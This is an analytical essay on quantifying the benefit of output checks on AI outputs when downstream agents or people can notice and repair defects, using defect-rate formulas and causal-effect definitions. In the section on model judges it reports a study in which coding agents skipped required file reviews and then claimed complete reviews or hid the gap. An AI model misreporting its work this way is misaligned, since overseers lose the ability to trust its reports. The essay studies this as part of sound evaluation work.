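# Measuring the benefit of output checks when downstream users can self-correct

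## Output checks and the users who come after them

An output check is a review of an AI model's output before a person or another program uses it. The check can be done by a program that rejects malformed data or by an editor who reads a machine-written article before it is published. Developers add these checks because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, make mistakes in fluent, well-formed text, and people often miss them when reading quickly.

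A generator produces an output, a check inspects it, and a consumer (a person, another model or a program) uses it for a further task, which succeeds or fails. A defect is an error in the output that would make the consumer's task fail if left uncorrected. A delivered defect is one that remains when the output reaches the consumer.

A user who receives a defective output may notice the defect and repair it. When users do this often, a check can remove many defects and barely change the final success rate. But every defect the check removes saves a task if the user would never have noticed any of them. An evaluator therefore needs to study the downstream users as well as the check to work out the check's value.

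### What a check can see

The output check that needs the fewest resources is the format validator, which tests the shape of an output, such as whether it parses as JSON (a common text format for structured data) or whether each field holds the right type of value. An executable test goes further by running code. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) describes a design for systems that write their own analytics code. Its verification stage does both, checking syntax, dependencies and data schema, and running the code when sample data is available.

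Other checks compare the output with a source. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, built one for credit card recommendations, where an optimiser picks the cards and an LLM writes the explanation. The LLM must also list the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and the check compares only this list with the optimiser's output. It therefore misses a false number in the explanation if the LLM leaves that number off the list. It also rejects a correct 2400.0 if the source has 2400.00.

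A model judge, a second LLM that evaluates the output, can handle questions that string comparison can't, but it makes its own errors. When Gupta had GPT-4o choose between pairs of explanations, it picked the first one in 83% of calls. Model reviewers can also misreport what they reviewed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which coding agents skipped files they had to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Human review has no fixed list of things to look for, which is its strength but also makes it hard to establish afterwards what the reviewer looked at.

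These checks test only what they were written to test. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned the logs of industrial work shifts into structured summaries. The incoming crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail all depended on these summaries. Every output was valid JSON, so an evaluator who had only a JSON parser would have reported no defects. But none of the outputs met the data contract, the agreed set of sections that each summary had to contain, filled in. Required sections lacked their subfields or held empty lists, and a crew member reading such a summary could easily have mistaken the gap for a quiet shift.

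The contract check was also narrow. It tested whether the required sections were present and not empty, which Microsoft itself calls more basic than factual accuracy. Compliance rose from zero to 47% after the engineers had ordinary software copy every fact already in the log and left only the judgements to the model. The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The engineers fixed those by having the system record what it had examined and not found, which raised compliance to 100%. That is a sensible repair for readers who need to know whether nothing happened or the section is missing, but a summary can pass the check and still misclassify an event. The evaluation also used only synthetic logs, so it cannot show whether the missing sections would have caused any mistakes on a real shift.

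### What happens to flagged output

Detecting a defect helps only if the system acts on it. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, part of the documentation for a library of validators, lists the responses a developer can choose when validation fails: log the failure and let the output through, raise an exception, send the output back to the model with an account of what failed, fix it with code, delete the offending field, or withhold the entire output. Most of these block, regenerate or repair the output. A system can also annotate it. In the *Discovery Agents* design, errors stop the generated code, while warnings let it run with caveats attached. Systems often combine responses. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) inspect each action an AI agent proposes and can pass it, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the action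 permanently and sends the whole history to a human.

All of these responses have side effects. Blocking removes the good parts of an output along with the bad. Gupta's system gives the LLM one chance to fix the claims that fail, then outputs only the claims that pass. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this repair step raised the share of claims that passed from 52.1% to 54.3%, but readers got about half a verified claim fewer per explanation on average.

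A check may fix only some of the errors in an output. Models often wrap JSON in the code fences that chat windows use for display, and a validator can strip these off. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) found that stripping the fences fixed under half of the wrapped failures from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the rest had other errors too. A pipeline that counts every stripped fence as a fix would report those remaining failures as solved. Checks can also break things that worked. In one trial in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), keyboard and reboot tests disturbed a working desktop, and a second agent had to restore it.

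The important difference for measurement is whether a check repairs output or only alerts the consumer. With a repairing check, the system replaces or corrects flagged output before delivery, so fewer defects reach the consumer. An alerting check leaves the defects in place and adds a warning, which helps only if the consumer acts on it.

### What self-correction means

In research, "self-correction" usually refers to a model improving its own answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as an initial response, then feedback on it, then a refined response. Judging an output check requires applying the idea to the consumer of the output, so self-correction here means that the consumer notices and repairs a delivered defect without help from the check. A consumer may be able to notice a defect but not repair it.

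The source of the feedback also matters a great deal. A consumer can reconsider an output without new information, or it can use outside feedback, such as a failed test. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models at the time struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself works in general tasks, but they found good results where reliable outside feedback was available.

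The claim that language models cannot correct themselves without new evidence is too broad. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gave 29 open-weight models a second pass with no new evidence, and some improved by more than 25 percentage points. Others got worse. On a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. A downstream user that reconsiders every output may therefore fix some errors but will also make some correct outputs wrong. A failed test differs from a second pass because it adds information about the world that was not in the answer.

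### Three consumers

A coding agent, an LLM that writes and runs programs to complete a task, is the consumer with the easiest access to outside feedback. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, illustrate how this goes. An agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. Before finishing, it tries an address that includes a port number, and the database program answers that no database called "db:5432" exists. The agent sees that its script has mistaken the host and port for the database's name, rewrites that part and tests again. (These agents are correcting their own work. An agent that inherits a faulty input has the same tools but has to suspect the input first.)

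Part of this ability comes from the software around the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that Google's agent framework has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance for reflection, and that OpenAI's framework turns a tool's exception into a message the model can read. For an evaluator, "the consumer" is therefore the model together with this software.

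An agent that can run code may still fail to fix its errors. Luo and colleagues found that agents almost always test their work, yet miss many errors and fail to fix many of those they find. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent saw a discrepancy during its own checks, attributed it to something outside its work, such as a fault in its test set-up, and stopped. The grader later failed the work on the same points.

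A later model in a pipeline is often much less able to catch an error. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four LLM agents for financial analysis: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Only the researcher sees the company's filings. In their opening example, the researcher reports a cost of $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst computes a growth rate from it, the writer attributes the growth to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer, which can check only whether the text is consistent with itself, approves the result. The later agents have no information that contradicts the number. They can still reject a figure that looks implausible, but without evidence they risk rejecting a correct one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts three possible events at a handover: the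 next model passes on an error, corrects it, or overrides a correct answer.

Human readers can in principle call the outgoing crew or pull the original document, which neither kind of model does easily, but even professionals with full access to the source sometimes don't check it. Gupta mentions three attorneys at a large US law firm who were sanctioned in February 2025 for a motion in which AI had fabricated eight of the nine cited cases. By mid-2026 a public database held over 1,400 court decisions about filings of this kind. This count can't be used to calculate a rate, because it leaves out fabrications that attorneys caught before filing and those that nobody has caught yet.

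The attorney's case also shows that a person's role depends on where in the chain you view it from. The attorney is the consumer of the drafting model's output, but to the judge, the attorney's reading was a human review that failed. An evaluator has to decide who is part of the check and who is a consumer before counting anything.

### A running example

Coding agents rely on tools, small programs that search files or query a database, and choose among them by reading plain-language descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, an agent cannot inspect a tool's code while it plans. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM-based checker to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them, and the checker classed 9.93% as inconsistent. Models already write some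 of these descriptions. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends having its model Claude revise them and then testing the result on fresh tasks.

Suppose a model writes a description for each tool in a software library. A check compares every description with the code and tests it with a sample call. The system rewrites any description that fails, so this is a repairing check. A coding agent then receives the descriptions and a task. The outcome is whether the finished work passes the task's own tests.

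Counting the defects a check finds gives the same weight to defects the agent can correct itself and defects it may not notice. For example, one description gives the wrong name for a parameter. The agent's first call fails, the error message contains the right name, and the second call works, so the check would have saved the agent one call. Another description, modeled on a case in Shi and colleagues, offers a search of local and cloud files when the code searches only local ones. The call succeeds and returns a plausible but incomplete list. This is a silent error, a well-formed but wrong output with no error message, and the agent may build the rest of its work on it.

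Agents do sometimes get past bad documentation. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) hid the names and descriptions of functions in a standard test of tool use, and found that a system could write useful descriptions from the results of an agent's calls. Whether a description is bad also depends on the agent reading it. In one experiment in *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026), deleting the label that marks a parameter as optional lowered the success rate of agents built on GPT-4o and GLM-5, but raised it by 7.5 percentage points for an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

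### Three questions that evaluations confuse

An output check can be judged by whether it finds errors, whether it improves the output that reaches the consumer, or whether it improves the final result. Reports on output checks often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

The measured benefit of output checks varied by stage in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. They planted 346 wrong figures and ran a number-matching program after each agent, passing corrections along. The program flagged 76.9% of the errors, and the share that reached the final report fell from 60.7% to 16.2%. But the reports' average quality score fell from 4.16 to 3.93 on a one-to-five scale. In about a third of the cases it caught, the program suppressed the wrong figure but the next agent did not insert the right one.

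They also tried the same program only once, after the last agent, and 58.4% of the errors survived. They take this as evidence that late checks fail because the information needed to verify a figure is no longer available by then. That may be true, but this late check had no means of correcting anything, so it could not have lowered the survival rate however many errors it found. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a late check that could correct errors would improve the delivered output. It also doesn't answer the third question, because nobody used these reports to make a financial decision.

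In the running example, the third question is whether the agent completes more tasks. Even if the check finds nearly every bad description and delivers far better ones, the agent might complete about as many tasks as before, because the check improves the outcome only by removing defects the agent would not have repaired itself.

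## Defining the benefit before measuring it

Simple arithmetic can separate a check's contribution from the repairs the user would have made anyway, before any experiment is run. In the running example, suppose for now that each coding task depends on one tool description.

### A check that repairs

Let e be the defect rate, the share of descriptions that contain a defect. The check catches a share s of these defects, and the system repairs a share r of the ones it catches. The check also raises a false alarm on a share f of the sound descriptions, and in a share h of those cases the rewrite spoils a description that was fine. The defect reduction V is the fall in delivered defects per description, or what the check removes minus what it adds:

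V = e·s·r − (1 − e)·f·h

This example uses the values e = 0.20, s = 0.80, r = 0.90, f = 0.05 and h = 0.10 for illustration. In a library of 1,000 descriptions, 200 have a defect. The check catches 160 of these, and the system repairs 144. The check also raises false alarms on 40 of the 800 sound descriptions, and four of the resulting rewrites introduce a defect. The agent therefore receives 60 defective descriptions instead of 200, so V is 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

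V is positive when the first term is larger than the second. With these values, the check increases defects overall only if fewer than about 0.7% of the descriptions are defective before the check. But a check that flagged half of the sound descriptions and spoiled half of those it flagged would add 20 points of defects while removing 14.4.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, uses the same formula with different letters and applies it to measurements from Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. After the AI edits a spreadsheet, Leni's software recalculates every formula and a small model compares the results with the task. On a benchmark of 400 tasks, this check ran on 397 spreadsheets, of which 40 contained errors. It caught eight of the 40 (s = 0.20), the system repaired six of those eight (r = 0.75), and none of the 357 correct spreadsheets set off a false alarm.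 The six repairs raised the success rate across the 400 tasks by 1.5 percentage points. Better detection could help more than better repair, since catching the other 32 errors could add up to 8 points, while repairing the two errors that were caught but not fixed could add only half a point.

These values come from a vendor's test of its own product, reported in a preprint, so they need independent replication. The test also involved no users. The benchmark's grader marks each spreadsheet as delivered and corrects nothing, so the 1.5 points measure V. An accountant who opened the same files might have spotted some of the six errors unaided, and the check would then have saved fewer than six pieces of work.

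To include the user, let c be the coding agent's recovery rate, the share of delivered defects that it both notices and repairs. Assume that the agent always succeeds when it has a sound description and that c is the same for every defect. Without the check, the agent fails on a share e·(1 − c) of its tasks. With the check, it fails on (e − V)·(1 − c). The difference is the end-to-end effect:

end-to-end effect = (1 − c)·V

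An agent with c = 0.95 completes 99.0% of its tasks without the check and 99.7% with it, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. An agent with c = 0.20 goes from 84.0% to 95.2%, a gain of 11.2 points. The check reduces failures by 70% for both agents.

Real agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the description. If an agent with a sound description completes three tasks in four, both gains shrink by a quarter, to about 0.5 and 8.4 points.

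The defect rate depends on both the task and the text. *RITE* (2026), a study of e-commerce agents that receive wrong data from their tools, gives the example of a rule with a threshold of 60 seconds of average watch time. Values of 64 and 77 seconds both clear it, so returning one instead of the other is an error but not a defect. An evaluator who counts it as a defect overstates e and credits the check with saving a task that was never at risk. The same error would be a defect for a user who needed the exact watch time.

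Many tasks need more than one tool, which makes the check more valuable. Suppose a task depends on five descriptions and defects occur independently. The agent with c = 0.20 then completes 41.8% of its tasks without the check and 78.2% with it, a gain of 36.4 percentage points. The agent with c = 0.95 gains 3.4 points. Dastidar makes the same prediction for long chains of dependent steps but calls it untested, because correcting one benchmark score removed the result that had seemed to support it.

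### When recovery differs between defects

The least realistic assumption is that c is the same for all defects. A check that runs a sample call will easily catch a wrong parameter name, but the agent would have fixed that defect by itself.

Suppose the agent recovers from 95% of the defects that the check catches but only 20% of those that the check misses. The check catches 80% of defects, so the average recovery rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80. An evaluator who put this average into the formula would predict a gain of (1 − 0.80) × 14 = 2.8 points. If the agent also recovers from 95% of the descriptions that the check spoils, the actual gain is (1 − 0.95) × 14 = 0.7 points. The prediction is too high because the defects that the check misses lower the average recovery rate, but the check can't save tasks that depend on those defects.

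Using the agent's average recovery rate can also underestimate the benefit of a check, when the check catches the defects that the agent is less able to recover from. If the agent recovers from 20% of the caught defects and 95% of the missed ones, the average is 35% and the predicted gain is 9.1 points. The actual gain is 11.2 points if spoiled descriptions are as hard for the agent as caught ones.

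The formula therefore needs two recovery rates. Let c₁ be the rate for the defects that the system repairs and c₂ the rate for the defects that it introduces:

end-to-end effect = e·s·r·(1 − c₁) − (1 − e)·f·h·(1 − c₂)

A check can remove far more defects than it adds and still lower the success rate. With c₁ = 0.99 and c₂ = 0.20, the repairs in the example raise the success rate by 0.14 percentage points, but the four spoiled descriptions lower it by 0.32. This could happen if the check mostly corrected wrong parameter names and its occasional bad rewrite described something the code doesn't do.

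*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) describes the same problem for software that helps radiologists find cancer on breast X-rays. The chance that both miss a cancer equals the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when they tend to miss the same cases. In the tool library, the check misses 20% of defects and the agent fails to recover from 20%. If these failures were independent, 4% of defects would get past both. With the unequal recovery rates above, 16% do, so the covariance is 12 points. An evaluator cannot calculate the covariance from average rates alone and has to record results defect by defect.

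Recovery differs this much in practice. The medical outlet Patient Care reported on a study of computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. Without seeing the marks, radiologists found 82.7% of the cancers that the software would have marked, but only 37.4% of those it would have left unmarked, so the software tended to mark cancers that radiologists were already likely to find.

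### A check that only alerts

The benefit of an alerting check depends on what the agent can do after a warning. The recovery rate c is the product of the noticing rate d and the repair rate q, so c = d × q. The noticing rate is the share of delivered defects that the agent notices unaided, and the repair rate is the share of noticed defects that it repairs.

Without a warning, the agent repairs a share d·q of the defects. If it heeds every warning, it notices all the defects that the check catches and repairs a share q of them. The gain on each caught defect is q − d·q. Leaving false alarms aside, this gives

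end-to-end effect = e·s·q·(1 − d)

In the example, e·s is 16 points. The table compares the two kinds of check for five agents. Gains are in percentage points, and recovery is equal for all defects.

| Agent | d | q | c | Repairing check | Alerting check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices little, repairs some | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| Notices little, repairs most | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
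| Notices most, repairs most | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Notices most, repairs little | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Notices and repairs nearly all | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The alerting check helps more when the agent is better at repairing the defects it notices. For an agent that notices a quarter of defects, raising the repair rate from 0.40 to 0.80 doubles the gain from this check, from 4.8 to 9.6 points. It also makes the repairing check slightly less useful, because the agent repairs more defects itself. An agent that notices more defects on its own gains less from either check. If it repairs 80% of the defects it notices, raising its noticing rate from 0.25 to 0.75 cuts the gain from the alerting check from 9.6 to 3.2 points.

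The recovery rate alone therefore can't predict how much warnings help. Two of the agents in the table have c = 0.20, but one gains 9.6 points from the warnings and the other 0.8, because the second already notices most defects and can't fix them. Luo and colleagues tested ten agents that work through a command line and found that they repaired only about half of the errors they detected in their own work. If that rate also held for faulty tool descriptions, even perfect warnings could save at most about half of the tasks at risk.

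The formula also applies the same q to every caught defect, although an evaluator can observe q only on defects the agent has noticed. Defects an agent notices by itself may be easier to repair than those it needs a warning to see, but a warning that names the fault could make the repair easier.

Radiologists' results show how the other assumptions can fail. In the study that Patient Care reported, radiologists found 82.7% of the marked cancers without the software's help and 83.1% with it. The software had also marked the 17.3% they missed without help, but they found almost none of those with it. They may have ignored the marks, or they may have already seen the features and judged them harmless. Strigini and colleagues distinguish between detecting a feature and classifying it as probable cancer. The software is meant to help only with detection, so a mark is no use to a radiologist who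 has already dismissed the feature. The percentages don't show which explanation is right.

Of the cancers the software didn't mark, radiologists found 37.4% without the software and 30.1% with it. The alerting formula has no term for this loss. It assumes that users look just as carefully when they get no warning, but some radiologists may have looked less carefully where they saw no mark. If so, an alerting check could lower d for the defects it misses, and that harm could outweigh the gain from the defects it catches.

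Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, found a similar pattern in data from 50 professionals who each read 180 X-ray cases with and without such software. The original study had found no significant average effect. In the reanalysis, the software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled readers on 15 harder ones. The formula can explain why strong readers gain less than weak ones, but not why they would do worse with the software. The estimated loss comes from only six people and depends on cut-offs that the researchers chose after seeing the data, so its size is very uncertain. It is still a good reason to examine groups of users and defects separately before accepting an average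 near zero.

### Which benefit counts

For a repairing check, an evaluator can report the effect for the actual user, (1 − c)·V, or the effect with self-correction prevented, which is V because c is then zero (as long as sound output still leads to success). For the agent with c = 0.95, these are 0.7 and 14 points. Reporting either number as "the benefit of the check" without further explanation will mislead some readers.

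Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, has names for both. The effect for the actual user is a total effect. The effect with self-correction held at a fixed level is a controlled direct effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the formal definition, which he presents as a review of existing ideas:

CDE_z(x, x\*; Y) = E(Y_xz − Y_x\*z)

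Here Y is the outcome, x and x\* are the two settings of the treatment, z is the level at which the experimenter fixes the variables between treatment and outcome, and E is the average over the population. For the tool library, Y is task success, x is the check switched on, x\* is the check switched off, and z is "no self-correction".

In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin may also affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Researchers need the total effect to decide whether the drug helps patients who keep using aspirin as they do now. To decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during the treatment, they need the drug's direct effect both with and without aspirin. Similarly, a team can use the total effect to decide whether to switch the check on for its present agent, but it needs the check's effect at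 other levels of self-correction to decide whether to change the agent's ability to correct itself.

The definition of the benefit has to include the level at which self-correction is held fixed. In the example, the check's benefit is 14 points if users correct nothing and zero if they correct every error. Pearl notes that when effects interact in this way, the chosen level should match the policy under study.

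An ordinary comparison with the check on and off measures only the total effect. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that randomising the treatment alone cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. The experimenter also has to control what happens between the check and the outcome, for example by stopping the agent from retrying failed calls. This can have unintended effects. An agent that cannot retry may also fail tasks for which it had a sound description, which would make the measured difference smaller than V.

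The argument for reporting the effect on the actual user is that it measures the benefit that user gets. A team that runs one agent and has no plans to replace it gains at most some time and money from repairs the agent would have made anyway. If a well-run experiment shows that the check makes no difference to this agent's success, that result correctly answers the team's question, even if V is large.

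Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *SWE-Skills-Bench* about agent skills, which are documents that teach a coding agent a procedure. As with an output check, the question is what a skill adds to an agent that may already do the right thing. They tested 98 skills on ten tasks each, with and without the skill, under four configurations (each a model together with the software that runs it). They found no significant effect for 92 skills, and the average share of tests passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. They conclude that a skill's usefulness is the difference it makes to a particular agent configuration.

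Their clearest example is a skill for Vitest, a testing tool. In one configuration, the agent installed the required software in only four of ten tasks without the skill and submitted untested code in the others. With the skill, it installed the software and ran the tests in all ten, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three configurations already installed the software in nine or ten of the tasks, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit. A team using one of those three would have been right to leave the skill out, even though it was useful in the first configuration.

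Han and colleagues also report that a skill's effect in one configuration hardly predicts its effect in another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ran each task only once per condition. If most of the true effects are close to zero, the measured differences are mostly noise, which would also produce low correlations. The Vitest case is more convincing because the run records show what the skill changed.

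V is worth reporting because users change. A developer may switch to a cheaper model, or publish the tool library for agents that nobody has tested. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gave three models the same verification step, which let them find out what had happened when a tool reported the wrong outcome. The rate of false final claims fell by 35 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang's explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol already reported outcomes conservatively enough to avoid these claims. The comparison between models uses only eight groups of tasks in an artificial environment, and Wang treats it as exploratory. But a developer who had tested the step only on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have learned that it could help the other two.

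Pearl makes a related argument for direct effects in general. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots. The direct effect carries over better from one population to another because, unlike the total effect, it doesn't depend on how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant.

V carries over to new settings less well than a biological effect does. It depends on the generator that writes the descriptions, since a better one lowers e, and on what the user needs, since an error that ruins one task may be harmless in another. An evaluator should therefore report V together with the check, the generator and the kind of task.

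A team that knows V and the recovery rate of a new agent can predict the end-to-end effect without running the full experiment. Strigini and colleagues call this "clear box" modelling, as opposed to a "black box" trial that only compares results with and without the tool. Clear box modelling can cover conditions that the trial did not include. In trials of cancer-detection software, for example, far more of the X-rays show cancer than in real screening, where less than 1% do, and this may change how radiologists read them. But Strigini and colleagues doubted that they could measure the parts separately and then combine them, because radiologists may work differently when the software is present. A coding agent may likewise test its tools less if its instructions state that someone has already checked the descriptions. Its recovery rate would then be lower with the check on, and a prediction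 based on the rate measured without the check would be too high.

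## How often users notice and repair errors

The tool-library example used invented noticing and repair rates. Measured rates vary widely depending on the kind of defect, the agent or person who receives the output, and what else they can compare it to. Most of the measurements come from 2026 preprints that other groups have not yet replicated.

### Errors with and without a message

Agents notice most of the defects that produce an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six language models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a stock-trading interface and a travel-booking service. In four of the five conditions, one fault occurred at a set point in the task. Three of the faults returned an explicit error: the tool timed out, had disappeared, or rejected the call as if someone had renamed a parameter. In the fourth, the call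 succeeded but the software silently altered the result, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, excluding those in which the planned fault never occurred. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a silent one. The rates for the three explicit faults were within a percentage point of each other, although a timeout needs only a retry and a missing tool needs a new plan. The error message seems to have mattered much more than how hard the fault was to fix. Timing doesn't explain the gap between explicit and silent errors, because timeouts and silent errors occurred at the same median step.

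Both figures probably overstate how often agents noticed errors. When the call had succeeded and nobody had tampered with it, agents still reported a problem in 26.8% of trials. If they raise false alarms at that rate whether or not there is a fault, they noticed about 44% of the silent errors and 88% of the explicit ones. This correction is rough, and the study could also understate noticing. A model judged from the agent's written reply whether it had noticed a fault, so an agent that noticed one but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

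In the tool library, a description with the wrong parameter name leads to much the same error as Kraishan's renamed parameter, which agents noticed in 91.2% of trials. The error from the description of a search of local and cloud files is harder to notice. An agent can notice a silent error only by comparing the result with something it already knows. Some of Kraishan's silent errors allowed this because a fuel level was higher than the tank could hold, or a list had lost an item that it contained a moment earlier. Nothing in a list of local files would look wrong in this way, so the noticing rate for this description could be well below 44%.

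Telling an agent to check for errors may not help it notice them. Kraishan instructed two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of silent errors with this instruction and 60.6% without it. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues found that a short disclaimer did improve detection, but their models judged a single output on request, while Kraishan's had to notice the fault in the middle of a task. An evaluator who measures d by showing an agent a tool description and asking whether it is correct will therefore probably overestimate d.

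More deliberation didn't help either. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with three from the same families that don't. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about as often. Three pairs are too few to support a general claim about reasoning models, and one of the three reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. All six models are also weaker than the best current agents. Still, the result is a reason to measure d for each new agent rather than assume that more deliberate agents notice more faults.

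### From noticing to repair

In Kraishan's data, agents that noticed a fault recovered more often than agents that missed the same type of fault (odds ratio 1.51). The association weakened to 1.29, and was no longer statistically significant, once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. With all fault types pooled, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they did not. Pooling hides any benefit of noticing because silent errors were the hardest to notice but among the easiest to recover from.

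Silent errors seemed easy to recover from because of how Kraishan measured recovery. A trial counted as recovered if the agent left the files, bookings and other records in the same state as in a run without the fault. An agent that reads a wrong number and passes it on to the user changes none of these records, so the trial counts as recovered even though the user has a wrong answer. The measure is also noisy, because two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time. These recovery figures are therefore unsuitable as estimates of c.

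Luo and colleagues come closer to measuring c, because they followed the same errors through detection and repair. For each run by their ten command-line agents, they found the first point where the agent had a complete solution. They rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on it to determine whether the solution was already wrong when the agent began checking it. On average, the agents detected 61.4% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected. Multiplying the two gives a recovery rate of about 0.30.

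The agents differed much more in repair than in detection. Detection rates ranged from 49% to 72%, while repair rates ranged from 24% to 76%. The repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the agents' final accuracy. A strong correlation is partly expected, because every repaired solution adds to the final accuracy and an agent that is good at a task tends to be good at fixing its own attempts.

If the coding agent in the tool library had these average rates, the repairing check would raise its success rate by 9.8 percentage points and the alerting check by 3.0. At the same detection rate, the alerting check would add 1.5 points with the lowest repair rate of the ten agents and 4.7 with the highest. A team choosing between the two kinds of check therefore needs to know its own agent's repair rate, since the published average could be far off.

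These were the agents' own errors. A delivered defect could be harder to recover from, because the agent first has to suspect its input. It could also be easier, because an agent that misread a task may repeat the misreading when it checks its own work.

An agent's approval of its own work is also weak evidence that the work is sound. When the agents' checks reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but only 51.5% of the solutions that passed those checks were right. An evaluator who counts only the errors the agent reports will miss many delivered defects.

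Training can also change recovery. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over from three smaller models once each had a complete solution, then check and repair it. Training the smaller models on the successful examples raised their pass rates on the same benchmark by 9.7 to 16.9 points. An update to an agent can therefore make a measured value of c out of date.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) report results that look much worse for repair. Their models answered maths and science questions, then reconsidered by either reviewing their own answer or debating with two other copies of the same model. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, 53% to 94% of the revised answers were wrong. These figures do not by themselves show that the repair rate q lies between 6% and 47%.

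That conclusion doesn't follow, because the study counts an error as detected whenever the answer changes. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that this measure cannot distinguish a deliberate correction from a change of format, random variation or a fresh attempt at the problem. The measure also misses real detections, because a model that detects a likely error but finds no better answer keeps its original one.

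The measure also includes answers that were already right. Nilayam and colleagues put these at under 2% of all changes, but that is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.7% of them, and about a third of the changed answers were right. Accuracy fell by 2 points, whereas it would have risen by about 7 if nearly all of those answers had started out wrong. The model must therefore have replaced right answers with wrong ones on roughly 9% of the questions, which is over 40% of its changes. The study kept unreadable answers below 6%, so they can't explain the whole gap. By the same arithmetic, the model corrected about 60% of the wrong answers it changed, rather than a third.

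The study therefore gives no usable estimate of q. It does show that when the model changes an answer without new evidence, the change is not a reliable sign of a correction. This is consistent with Zhang's finding that a second pass can introduce more errors than it fixes.

### A second source for the same fact

A consumer can also get past an error without noticing it, if it gets the correct information from somewhere else. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemDoctor* on an AI assistant that answers questions using written records of past conversations and some of the images from them. They chose questions that the assistant answered correctly, then edited the records behind each answer to leave out the needed fact or give a plausible wrong value. They also ran every case with a harmless edit, usually just reordering the sentences, to see how often the answer would go wrong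 anyway.

| Planted error | Fact available elsewhere in memory | Cases | Wrong answers after the error | Wrong answers after the harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact left out | No | 49 | 61% | 2% |
| Fact left out | Yes | 81 | 9% | 4% |
| Wrong value | No | 75 | 71% | 3% |
| Wrong value | Yes | 58 | 12% | 2% |

A missing fact raised the rate of wrong answers by 59 points when nothing else in memory contained it, but by only 5 points when another record or image did. Wrong values raised the rate by 68 and 10 points, respectively. Jiang and colleagues did not randomly choose which facts had a second source, and questions about facts that appear in several places may be easier for other reasons. But the differences are so large that this is unlikely to explain them.

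The low failure rates don't show that the assistant corrected anything. It may have compared two records and rejected the bad one, or it may have used the good record and ignored the other, without noticing or repairing any error. In the second case, the planted error was not a defect for that question, because the answer would have been right anyway. In the formula, that lowers e rather than raising c.

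In the tool library, a separate guide stating that the search covers only local files could protect the agent from the false description. Deleting the guide would make the check more valuable without changing the check or the agent. An evaluator who tests the check only with the guide available will underestimate its benefit for users who don't have the guide.

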